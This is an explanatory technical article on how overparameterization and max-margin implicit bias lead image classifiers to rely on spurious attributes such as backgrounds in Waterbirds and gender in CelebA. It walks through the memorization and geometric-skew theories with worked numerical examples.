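# How Overparameterization and Margin Maximization Worsen Reliance on Spurious Attributes

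## Background: spurious attributes, worst-group accuracy and models that fit all their training data

An image classifier learns to use whatever features of its labelled training examples help predict the label. Some features, such as a pelican's bill, are reliable wherever the photograph is taken. Others only tend to appear alongside the object. Most photographs of pelicans also contain water, so a model can score well by detecting water, but it will then mislabel a pelican standing in a car park. Researchers call the link between water and pelicans a spurious correlation, meaning one that holds in the data at hand but fails elsewhere.

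Larger models usually score better on average, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that these models can score worse on the examples where the spurious correlation does not hold. Most of the terms needed to explain this result are easiest to learn from two datasets.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cropping birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The photographs came from a collection that includes the species and a pixel-level outline of each bird. Water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other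 birds count as landbirds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

The same paper set up the second task on CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs with annotated attributes. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. This correlation was already in the collection, which has very few blond men.

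Each dataset has two labels and two values of the accompanying attribute, which makes four groups. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the counts:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
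| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set, or 95%. Its average accuracy is high even though it misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, because those two groups are small.

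The smallest training group has only 56 images, so a test set drawn in the same proportions would give almost no information about accuracy on that group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set, which gives 642 waterbirds on land. When they report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, the water-detecting rule would score 50% instead of 95%. Researchers can't create more images of blond men for CelebA in the same way. Its test set has 180 of them, so each image changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

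Both datasets are old by machine learning standards, but researchers still use them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes both among its four widely used benchmarks.

### Features, groups and the two kinds of accuracy

A *core feature* is an input feature whose relation to the label holds in every setting, such as the bird itself in Waterbirds. A *spurious feature*, such as the background, correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Some papers use "invariant" or "stable" instead of "core", and "shortcut" instead of "spurious".

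The label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each equal $+1$ or $-1$, with $y=+1$ for a waterbird and $a=+1$ for a water background. The *majority groups* are those where the attribute agrees with the label ($a=y$), and the *minority groups* are those where it disagrees ($a=-y$).

This definition fits Waterbirds well and CelebA badly. If female goes with blond, then non-blond women are a "minority" group, even though they are the largest group in the dataset. Luo and colleagues mark only blond men as the minority in CelebA, which is the sensible reading. The two datasets differ because gender carries almost no information within CelebA's larger class. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, but so are 52% of the non-blond people. A rule using gender alone could therefore do no better than always predicting "not blond". Gender is still useful when hair color is hard to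 identify. Since 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, using gender in these cases improves a model's average accuracy but causes more errors on blond men.

The standard way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM, which means minimizing the average loss over the training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on example $i$, and its sign gives the predicted label, $+1$ or $-1$. The loss $\ell$, usually the logistic loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, shrinks as the output moves further to the correct side. The formula does not include groups. Every image has the same weight $1/n$, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the total weight.

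*Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on whichever group the model does worst, and worst-group error is 100% minus that. The water-detecting rule has 95% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. A coin flip gets about 50% on both, so it is the better classifier by worst-group accuracy. This is the right measure for someone who will deploy the model where the groups occur in different proportions, or who minds that one kind of person gets all the errors.

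### Models that fit everything

A model is *overparameterized* when it has more capacity than it needs to reach zero training error. The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with one weight per input feature. If the feature vectors of the $n$ training examples are linearly independent, which requires at least $n$ features, then the equations $w\cdot x_i=y_i$ have a solution for any labels, even random ones.

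Fitting every training example correctly is called *interpolation*. A model can do this by learning something general, such as the shape of a duck's bill, or by *memorization*, which here means fitting an example through details peculiar to it (an odd patch of leaves in one photograph, say), so that the fit does not carry over to similar unseen examples. Most interpolating models do some of both. Their training accuracy is 100% on every group, including minority groups, so good and bad solutions differ in accuracy only on new images.

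Models that fit all their training data usually don't do badly on new data on average, though textbooks used to warn that they would. In *double descent*, test error falls again as a model grows past the size at which it first fits all its training data. Theory on *benign overfitting* partly explains this. A model with many spare dimensions can absorb the noise in its training labels through many tiny adjustments, which barely change its predictions on other inputs.

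An overparameterized model has infinitely many weight settings that fit the data equally well. Some use the bird and some use the background. The loss barely distinguishes them, so the result depends on the *implicit bias* of the training procedure, its tendency to end at one kind of solution among the many that fit. For linear models, this bias can be described exactly in terms of a margin.

### Largest margin and smallest norm

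The *margin* of an example is its label times the model's output, $y_i f(x_i)$. It is positive when the model classifies the example correctly, and larger when the output is further on the correct side of zero. A linear model that gives every training example a positive margin is a *separator*, and data that have a separator are *linearly separable*.

Margins alone are a poor way to compare separators, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing a single classification. Something has to fix the scale. One way is to hold the length of the weight vector, its norm $\|w\|=\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots}$, at 1 and look for the largest smallest margin:

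$$\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w\cdot x_i).$$

The solution is the *max-margin classifier*. Geometrically, it is the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. The other way is to require a margin of at least 1 on every example and look for the shortest weight vector that manages it:

$$\min_w\ \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

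This is the hard-margin support vector machine, or SVM, a standard method from the 1990s. The two problems have the same answer up to scale. Let $\hat w$ solve the second problem. Its smallest margin must be exactly 1, since otherwise we could shrink it slightly and still satisfy the constraints. Dividing $\hat w$ by its norm gives a vector of length 1 with smallest margin $1/\|\hat w\|$. Suppose some other vector $u$ of length 1 had a larger smallest margin $m$. Then $u/m$ would give every example a margin of at least 1, and its norm would be $1/m$, which is less than $\|\hat w\|$. This is impossible because $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that satisfies the constraints. The largest achievable margin is therefore $1/\|\hat w\|$.

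The argument also holds for norms other than the Euclidean norm, because it relies only on the fact that scaling the weights scales the norm. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) states the same equivalence for two different matrix norms.

For example, a training set might have two positive examples at $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, and two negative examples at the mirror-image points $(-0.5, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, -0.5)$. The weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ give all four examples a margin of 1, with a norm of about 0.71. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate also separates the data, but that coordinate is only 0.5 at the point $(1.5, 0.5)$, so the classifier needs weights $(0, 2)$ to reach a margin of 1 there. Its norm is 2, nearly three times as large. Both classifiers are perfect on the training data, and the max-margin criterion picks the first because it reaches the required margins with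 a smaller norm.

This second form, smallest norm with all margins at least 1, is more useful for thinking about spurious features. A model can fit the data through the bird, the background, memorized details or a combination of these. Each way of fitting the data needs a certain amount of norm to bring every margin up to 1, and the solution is the combination that needs the least.

### Where gradient descent ends up

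Hardly anyone training a neural network asks for a maximum margin. They run gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for linear models this leads to the max-margin classifier anyway. Their theorem covers any linearly separable dataset, any starting point, any sufficiently small step size, and smooth decreasing losses whose tail shrinks exponentially, the logistic loss among them. After $t$ steps the weights have the form

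$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the minimum-norm separator from the previous problem and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than the first term (for almost all datasets it stays bounded). The length of $w(t)$ goes to infinity while its direction settles on that of $\hat w$. Only the direction affects how the model classifies.

The weights grow without limit because the logistic loss never reaches zero, and once a model separates the data, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. This growth changes how much each example contributes to the gradient, which is roughly proportional to $e^{-\text{margin}}$. If one example has margin 5 and another has margin 10, the first contributes about 150 times as much. Doubling all the weights raises the margins to 10 and 20, and the first then contributes about 22,000 times as much. Late in training, nearly all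 of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, the *support vectors*. The weights end up as a positively weighted sum of those few examples, each multiplied by its label, which is the condition that characterizes the solution of the SVM problem.

Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, so a training run can reach a negligible loss while its direction is still some distance from the max-margin one.

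The theorem holds exactly for linear models trained with plain gradient descent. For other models and optimizers, the max-margin classifier is a reasonable first approximation. Lyu and Li extended the theorem in 2019 to homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a fixed power of that constant. As *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) recounts, the guarantee there is weaker, because any direction the weights settle on satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of a max-margin problem but need not be the best solution. Adam, the usual optimizer in deep learning, adapts the step size for each weight separately. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) describes how Adam, when it uses the whole dataset at every step, maximizes a margin measured against the largest single weight instead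 of the Euclidean norm. On some datasets, Adam maximizes the Euclidean margin if it processes one example at a time. It also does so if the small constant that prevents division by zero is kept fixed, according to results that *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reviews.

The loss has no term that favours a spurious feature. A large model could classify nearly every image in Waterbirds by the bird and memorize the few where the bird is hard to make out. It would then reach 100% accuracy on the training set and still recognize a duck in a forest. Why does training so often produce a model that instead classifies by the background and memorizes the exceptions?

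## Why memorizing a few minority examples can cost less than learning the core feature

In their 2020 paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues explain reliance on spurious attributes in terms of the classifier's norm. Memorizing a training example takes some extra weight, so the norm grows with the number of examples memorized. In Waterbirds, a classifier that uses the background has to memorize only the minority images. One that uses the bird may have to memorize more, if some of the birds are hard to make out. In that case, the smallest-norm solution relies on the background.

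The claim that larger models can make spurious correlations worse began with this paper. The claim often sounds broader than the paper's experiments, where the harm appeared only in comparisons between models trained in a particular way.

### The experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds

That way of training is called *reweighting*. It multiplies the loss on each example by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is the share of the training set in the example's group, so each group contributes equally to the total loss. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Reweighting needs group labels only during training.

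The CelebA experiments used ResNet10, a small convolutional network, trained at widths from 1 to 96. In the Waterbirds experiments, only a logistic regression was trained. Its inputs were computed by passing each photograph through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplying the resulting features by a random matrix, and setting the negative values to zero. The size of this model is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000.

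| Task | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet10, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide ResNet10s that interpolate | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that interpolate | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error, by contrast, fell with model size on both tasks. Among the interpolating models, test error was highest for the smallest groups, which were blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. The widest networks correctly classified every blond man in the training set but misclassified more than 60% of those in the test set.

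Plain ERM's worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and near 44% on Waterbirds at every model size, while its average error fell as low as 4.6% and 4.2%, respectively. Sagawa and colleagues' slides on the work include a typical case, a Waterbirds model with 3% average error that misclassifies 0.4% of landbirds on land but 40% of waterbirds on land.

Small models trained with ERM already relied on the spurious attribute, and making them larger did no further harm. Small reweighted models had much better worst-group error than small ERM models, but large reweighted models had little or none of that advantage. The distinction between ERM and reweighting matters for reading later work, such as *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021), which found no harm from size under ERM.

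Reweighting helps a small model because a model that can't memorize gets the minority images wrong when it relies on the background, and reweighting increases the loss from those mistakes. A large model can rely on the background and still get every training image right, so it avoids that added loss. The experiments on photographs can't show why a large model doesn't learn to recognize the bird and memorize the hard cases instead, because the groups differ in too many ways.

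### A simulation with two controls

Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset of 3,000 training points, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each input consists of 200 numbers. The first 100 are core features, each equal to the label $y$ plus noise of variance 100. The other 100 are spurious features, each equal to the attribute $a$ plus noise of variance 1.

A single core feature is nearly useless, since its signal is 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation to 1, and a classifier that uses this average misclassifies about 16% of examples in every group. Averaging the spurious features reduces their standard deviation to 0.1, which is enough to recover the attribute almost every time. The attribute agrees with the label on 90% of the training points.

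The model was again a reweighted logistic regression on random features, and it reproduced the pattern from the photographs. An underparameterized model had the best worst-group test error, 28.5%. Highly overparameterized models levelled off at about 55%, although their average error was lower. They had zero training error on both the majority and minority groups, but at test time they did very well on the majority groups and poorly on the minority groups. This gap has to come from the spurious features, because the groups here differ only in whether the attribute agrees with the label. In real photographs, one group might also have blurrier pictures or more labelling mistakes.

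Removing the spurious signal confirmed this. The 100 spurious features were centred on zero instead of on $a$, so they contained only noise. With this change, increasing model size no longer did harm, and an overparameterized model had the best worst-group error.

They then varied two properties of the data. One was the *majority fraction* $p_{\text{maj}}$, the share of training points in the majority groups. With the groups balanced at 50%, overparameterized models had lower worst-group error than every underparameterized model. The harm from overparameterization grew as the majority fraction rose, although a higher fraction hurt underparameterized models too.

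The other property is the *spurious-core information ratio*,

$$r_{\text{s:c}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2},$$

the noise variance of the core features divided by that of the spurious features. It is 100 in the default dataset, and a higher value means that the spurious features give a clearer reading of the attribute than the core features give of the label. The authors changed only the spurious noise, so that the best classifier using core features alone stayed equally good throughout. Small models hardly responded to the change. Large models got worse as the ratio rose, and they fell behind the small ones only once it reached about 1 or more.

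Increasing model size did harm only when both properties were high enough. This fits an explanation based on how many exceptions, or misclassified training points, each rule leaves the model to memorize. In the default dataset, a rule that follows the spurious attribute is wrong on the 300 minority points, while a rule that follows the core features is wrong on 476 of all 3,000 points, or about 16%. If training favours the solution with fewer exceptions, it should favour the spurious rule. With balanced groups, the spurious rule has 1,500 exceptions and the core rule still has 476, so training should favour the core rule, as it did in the simulation.

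### A linear model with room to memorize

It is hard to say exactly what memorization means in a model built on random features. For the theory, Sagawa and colleagues switched to a linear model whose inputs include a separate set of features that are useful for nothing except memorizing. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\right).$$

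Here $\mathcal N(m,v)$ is the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $I_N$ means the noise features are independent. Dividing their variance by $N$ keeps the squared length of each example's noise vector close to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, however many noise features there are.

When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of a noise vector with itself is about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, while its dot product with another example's noise vector is typically about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sqrt N$. With a million noise features, the second is a thousand times smaller than the first.

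Suppose the model memorizes training example $i$ by adding $\alpha$ times that example's noise vector to its weights. Its output on example $i$ changes by about $\alpha\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, while its output on every other example, including new ones, barely changes. The model can therefore correct one training example without learning anything that generalizes.

Raising the margin of one example by $\delta$ requires a coefficient of size $\delta/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, which adds $\delta^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. Since the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, these increases add up across examples. The squared norm therefore grows in proportion to the number of memorized examples if each margin is raised by a similar amount.

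With enough noise features, the training data are linearly separable, and logistic regression converges to the max-margin classifier whether or not it is reweighted. We can then work out what the model learns by comparing the norms of separators. "An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" first compares two extreme kinds of separator, one that ignores the core feature and one that ignores the spurious feature.

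A separator that ignores the core feature can give the spurious feature a fixed weight large enough to bring every majority example to a margin of 1. In the proof, the spurious noise is so small that $x_{\text{spu}}$ always lies within 0.2 of $+1$ or $-1$, so a weight of 1.3125 gives majority examples a margin of at least $0.8\times1.3125=1.05$. The same weight pushes minority examples the wrong way, to a margin as low as $-1.2\times1.3125=-1.575$. Memorization has to raise each of these by about 2.6. The squared norm of the whole separator satisfies

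$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\le \gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and $\gamma_1,\gamma_2$ are constants. The number of majority examples does not appear in this bound.

For a separator that ignores the spurious feature, the difficulty is the noise in the core feature. On some examples the noise outweighs the signal, and $x_{\text{core}}$ has the wrong sign. Giving the core feature more weight only makes these examples more wrong, so the separator has to memorize them whatever weight it chooses. They make up a fraction $\Phi(-1/\sigma_{\text{core}})$ of the data, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This fraction is the same in the majority and minority groups, which gives a bound in terms of the full sample size $n$:

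$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

If the minority is a small enough part of the sample, the first norm is smaller than the second.

### The theorem

The max-margin classifier can use both features, so comparing the two extremes isn't a proof. The full theorem covers every separator. It assumes a majority fraction of at least $1-\frac{1}{2001}$, at least 100 minority examples, core noise of variance at least 1, very small spurious noise, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ no larger than $n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of majority examples. For large enough $N$, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than guessing.

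The max-margin solution has the smallest norm of any separator, so its norm can't exceed that of the separator that uses only the spurious feature. This limits how much it can memorize, and it can make large corrections on at most 0.5% of the majority examples. But a separator with low worst-group error has to rely mostly on the core feature, and the noise in that feature would force it to memorize far more of the majority than this limit allows. The max-margin classifier must therefore put enough weight on the spurious feature to misclassify at least two thirds of some minority group.

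The second half of the theorem covers a model that can't memorize because it has no noise features. With the same majority fraction, core noise of variance 1 and no spurious noise, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the sample size goes to infinity. Reweighting balances the groups, and in balanced groups the spurious attribute doesn't predict the label. The ideal weights are $2/\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one, which give an error of about 16%.

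The linear model and the simulation agree closely when overparameterized, once the variances are adjusted for the averaging of 100 features. They differ when the models are very small, because a few random features can't represent the core signal well, while the linear model has direct access to it.

### A count with 1,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 50 of them in the minority. The core noise has variance 1, the spurious feature exactly equals the attribute, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ is 1, and $N$ is very large.

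A classifier that gives the spurious feature a weight of 1 and ignores the core feature has a margin of 1 on all 950 majority examples. Its margin is $-1$ on the 50 minority examples, so it has to memorize them. Raising each of those margins to 1 takes a correction of 2, which adds $2^2=4$ to the squared norm, for a total of $1+50\times4=201$.

A classifier that uses only the core feature gets $\Phi(-1)=15.9\%$ of the examples wrong before it memorizes anything, or about 159 examples, roughly 151 from the majority and 8 from the minority. It has to memorize more than three times as many examples as the spurious-feature classifier.

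The count understates the difference in norm, because examples on the correct side of zero can also have margins below 1. The minimum-norm core-only separator has a core weight of about 0.67 and a squared norm of about 463. At that core weight, 68% of the examples need at least a small correction.

The same reasoning gives the cost of any mixture of the two features. Each example needs a correction equal to its shortfall from a margin of 1, so the smallest squared norm for given weights is

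$$w_{\text{core}}^2+w_{\text{spu}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\big(0,\;1-y_i(w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core},i}+w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu},i})\big)^2.$$

Minimizing this expression numerically, with averages over the noise in place of one particular sample, gives the following results:

| Features allowed | Core weight | Spurious weight | Examples wrong before memorizing | Squared norm | Minority test error |
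|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious only | 0 | 0.90 | 50 | 191 | 100% |
| Core only | 0.67 | 0 | 159 | 463 | 16% |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.84 | 42 | 138 | 79% |

The best spurious-only weight is 0.90 instead of 1 because making tiny corrections on the majority examples allows slightly smaller corrections on the minority ones. The last row shows the max-margin classifier. Its use of the core feature lets it classify about a fifth of new minority examples correctly, but it still gets the rest wrong.

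The sum in the formula is a squared version of the SVM's hinge loss on the core and spurious features, and it weights every example equally. Once a model can memorize freely, it therefore learns core and spurious weights much like those of a small model trained without reweighting, even if its own training objective reweights the examples.

### An extreme majority and a noisy core feature

A majority fraction of 2000/2001 is 99.95%, compared with 95% in Waterbirds. With the required 100 minority examples, this means at least 200,000 majority examples. Taken literally, the theorem does not apply to either image dataset or to the paper's simulation.

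Most of this gap comes from the method of proof. In the proof, memorizing one minority example can add as much as 6.8 units of squared norm, while a majority example counts as memorized once it adds 0.81. The norm allowed for one minority example would therefore be enough to memorize about 8.4 majority examples. With 2,000 majority examples for every minority one, that is 0.42% of the majority, just under the 0.5% limit that the rest of the argument needs. In the worked example, the majority share is only 95% and the minority error is still 79%, so the mechanism doesn't need the extreme share, at least in this linear model.

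The noise in the core feature is a more serious limitation. When the core feature is unreliable, the spurious feature adds information about the training distribution, so any method that aims for average accuracy should use it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) made this objection to several theories of spurious correlation, including this one, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They pointed out that even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible average error on the training distribution, relies on the spurious feature when the core feature is noisy.

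In the worked example, optimizing for average accuracy could explain much of the overparameterized classifier's minority error. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the best possible average accuracy, adds $2x_{\text{core}}$ to $2.94\,a$, where 2.94 is the logarithm of the 19-to-1 odds that the attribute agrees with the label. It classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if the core feature exceeds 1.47, which happens 32% of the time, so its minority error is 68% without any memorization. The overparameterized classifier's minority error is only somewhat worse, at 79%. In the paper's simulation, the same calculation gives the Bayes-optimal classifier a minority error of about 54%, close to the 55% at which the large models levelled off.

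In these two settings, then, the model relies on the spurious feature mostly because the feature carries real information about the label. This agrees with the ERM results and with a trade-off that *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for regression, where relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss on data like the training data. Model size still matters. Reweighting the groups is meant to produce a classifier that ignores the attribute. A small model learns such a classifier, with 16% error in the worked example, while a large one ends up near the ordinary ERM solution.

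There is at best suggestive evidence that deep networks memorize the minority in the way the theory describes. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, then set to zero a few channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) with the largest loss gradients. Removing two channels changed the training accuracy on landbirds on water by 11.96 percentage points, or 22 images out of 184. Removing up to three never changed a majority group's accuracy by more than 2.15 points. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, as expected if those channels held details of particular training images.

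However, this network was far from fitting all its training data. It classified only 48% of the training landbirds on water and 70% of the training waterbirds on land correctly. A group with accuracy near 50% probably has many images close to the decision boundary, where almost any damage to the network would change their predicted class. The result is consistent with memorization in a few channels, but closeness to the boundary is a simpler explanation that it doesn't rule out.

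Menon, Rawat and Kumar found in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, a direct reply to the 2020 paper, that large networks still learn the core feature to some extent. In the internal representations of networks trained with ERM, the four groups still formed reasonably distinct clusters. They kept those representations and either retrained only the final classification layer or moved the decision threshold for each group. After this correction, larger models could have lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Similarly, the linear model's max-margin solution keeps a core weight of 0.47 and errs because it gives the spurious feature more weight.

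The memorization argument weakens as the core feature gets less noisy. In the example with 1,000 points, a core-only classifier has to memorize 159 when the noise variance is 1, but only 50 when it is 0.37, the same number as the spurious-feature classifier. At a variance of 0.25 it memorizes 23, and with no noise, none. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that their theory assumes the spurious feature is less noisy than the core one, which may not hold in practice. Even when a photograph clearly shows the species, the features a fixed network extracts from it may be noisy. The best small model on Waterbirds misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group, so this kind of noise may well be part of the explanation there. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that linear classifiers rely on the spurious feature even when the core feature separates the training data perfectly and a core-only classifier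 would have nothing to memorize.

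## Why a max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature even when the core feature is perfect

Nagarajan and colleagues investigated why a classifier would use the spurious feature when it has nothing to memorize. They studied tasks so simple that there seems to be no reason for a classifier to use that feature.

### Tasks that ought to be easy

They call a task "easy to learn" if it meets five constraints, each of which rules out a more obvious explanation for failure.

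| Constraint | What it requires | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully predictive core features | A classifier using only core features makes no errors in any setting | The spurious feature supplies information that a noisy core feature lacks |
| Identical core distribution | Core features have the same distribution in training and testing | Test objects are harder to recognize, for example because something hides part of the animal |
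| Conditional independence | Among examples with the same label, the core features don't depend on the spurious feature | The classifier exploits a relation between the two features that holds only in training |
| Two-valued spurious feature | In training, the spurious feature is a single number, $+B$ or $-B$ | Many weak spurious features add up to a strong one |
| Separate coordinates | The input lists core and spurious features separately | The classifier picks up the spurious feature because it shares a coordinate with a core feature |

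The second constraint matters because a max-margin classifier can misclassify harder test examples even when the data has no spurious feature. Suppose the true boundary is at a core value of $-0.5$, but the training examples all have core values of $\pm2$ or $\pm3$. The max-margin boundary is then at 0, so the classifier mislabels a positive test example at $-0.4$.

Nagarajan and colleagues also ran two experiments that break the last two constraints. In one, they added a second channel to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each pixel in that channel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time, but the sum of all the pixels almost always revealed the label. When every pixel disagreed with the label at test time, the network's accuracy fell to 0. In the other, they drew a line through one color channel of every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.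 The line had no relation to the class, but making it brighter at test time lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27 percentage points. When they removed the photograph from that channel and left only the line, brightening the line had no effect.

In the easy tasks, a linear classifier can separate the classes using the core features alone, so these tasks also rule out the explanation that networks prefer spurious features because they are simpler.

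### Four points that cause no trouble

The simplest easy task has one core feature, which always equals the label, and one spurious feature, which equals the label with probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise. Its inputs are the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$, which correspond to the four groups in Waterbirds.

Multiplying each input by its label leaves only two distinct points, written as (core, spurious): $(1,1)$ for the majority and $(1,-1)$ for the minority. A margin of at least 1 on both requires

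$$w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}}\ge 1,\qquad w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}}\ge 1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $w_{\text{core}}\ge1$, so the shortest solution is $(1,0)$. The max-margin classifier ignores the background completely. This is true even if only one training example in a million is in the minority, because repeating an example adds no new constraint. Only when there are no minority examples at all does the second inequality disappear, and the solution becomes $(0.5,0.5)$. (Gradient descent stopped after finitely many steps does use the background here, but that is a separate effect of group frequencies, called statistical skew.)

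The max-margin classifier behaved very differently on real images. Nagarajan and colleagues built a task called Binary-MNIST, which separates the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They turned each image into 50,000 random features and added one spurious number, $+100$ or $-100$, to represent the background. At test time, this number never matched the label. As the share of training images on which it matched the label rose from 50% to 100%, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. A task using two CIFAR-10 classes gave similar results.

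### Hard examples and the growing norm

In the four-point dataset, every example is equally easy to recognize, because the core feature is always exactly 1 or $-1$. Handwritten digits vary more, and some 4s look a lot like 9s. A classifier that uses only core features needs large weights to give those 4s a margin of 1.

Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to the core features alone, using training sets of up to 6,400 images. The classifiers' norm grew with the number of images on both Binary-MNIST and the two CIFAR-10 classes. In their slides, they describe the same result as a margin on the core features that shrinks as the training set grows.

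The norm can't fall when examples are added, because each one adds a constraint, but it can stay the same, as it does with the four points. The theory assumes the substantial growth observed on real data rather than deriving it. The researchers suspect that the norm grows because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples, but they have no proof.

If this is right, a small minority group will often have no hard examples, even when such examples are equally common in every group. If one image in 100 is hard, a majority group of 950 images almost certainly includes a hard one, but a minority group of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none. The core features then separate the minority examples more easily than the majority ones, only because the minority sample is small. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reports this pattern in a simulated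 task with two features, where the margin on a group with few samples was much larger than the task's true margin.

*Geometric skew* is the resulting difference in norm. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest weight vector that uses only core features and gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the shortest such vector when only the minority examples need that margin. The skew is large when $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is much smaller than $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$.

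### A two-point example

Suppose the training set has a hard majority example at $(0.5,1)$ and an easy minority example at $(2,-1)$, and the boundary passes through the origin. The coordinates are again (core, spurious), multiplied by each example's label.

A core-only classifier needs a weight of 2 to give the majority example a margin of 1, so its norm is 2. The minority example alone would need a weight of only 0.5. The max-margin classifier gives both examples a margin of exactly 1:

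$$0.5\,w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{spu}}=1,\qquad 2\,w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{spu}}=1.$$

The solution is $(0.8,0.6)$, whose norm of 1 is half that of the core-only classifier. On the majority example, the core feature contributes 0.4 to the margin and the spurious feature contributes 0.6. On the minority example, the core feature contributes 1.6 and the spurious feature subtracts 0.6, which leaves a margin of 1.

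A hard minority example at $(0.5,-1)$ in the test set has a margin of $0.4-0.6=-0.2$ under the max-margin classifier, which therefore gets it wrong. The core-only classifier would get it right with a margin of 1.

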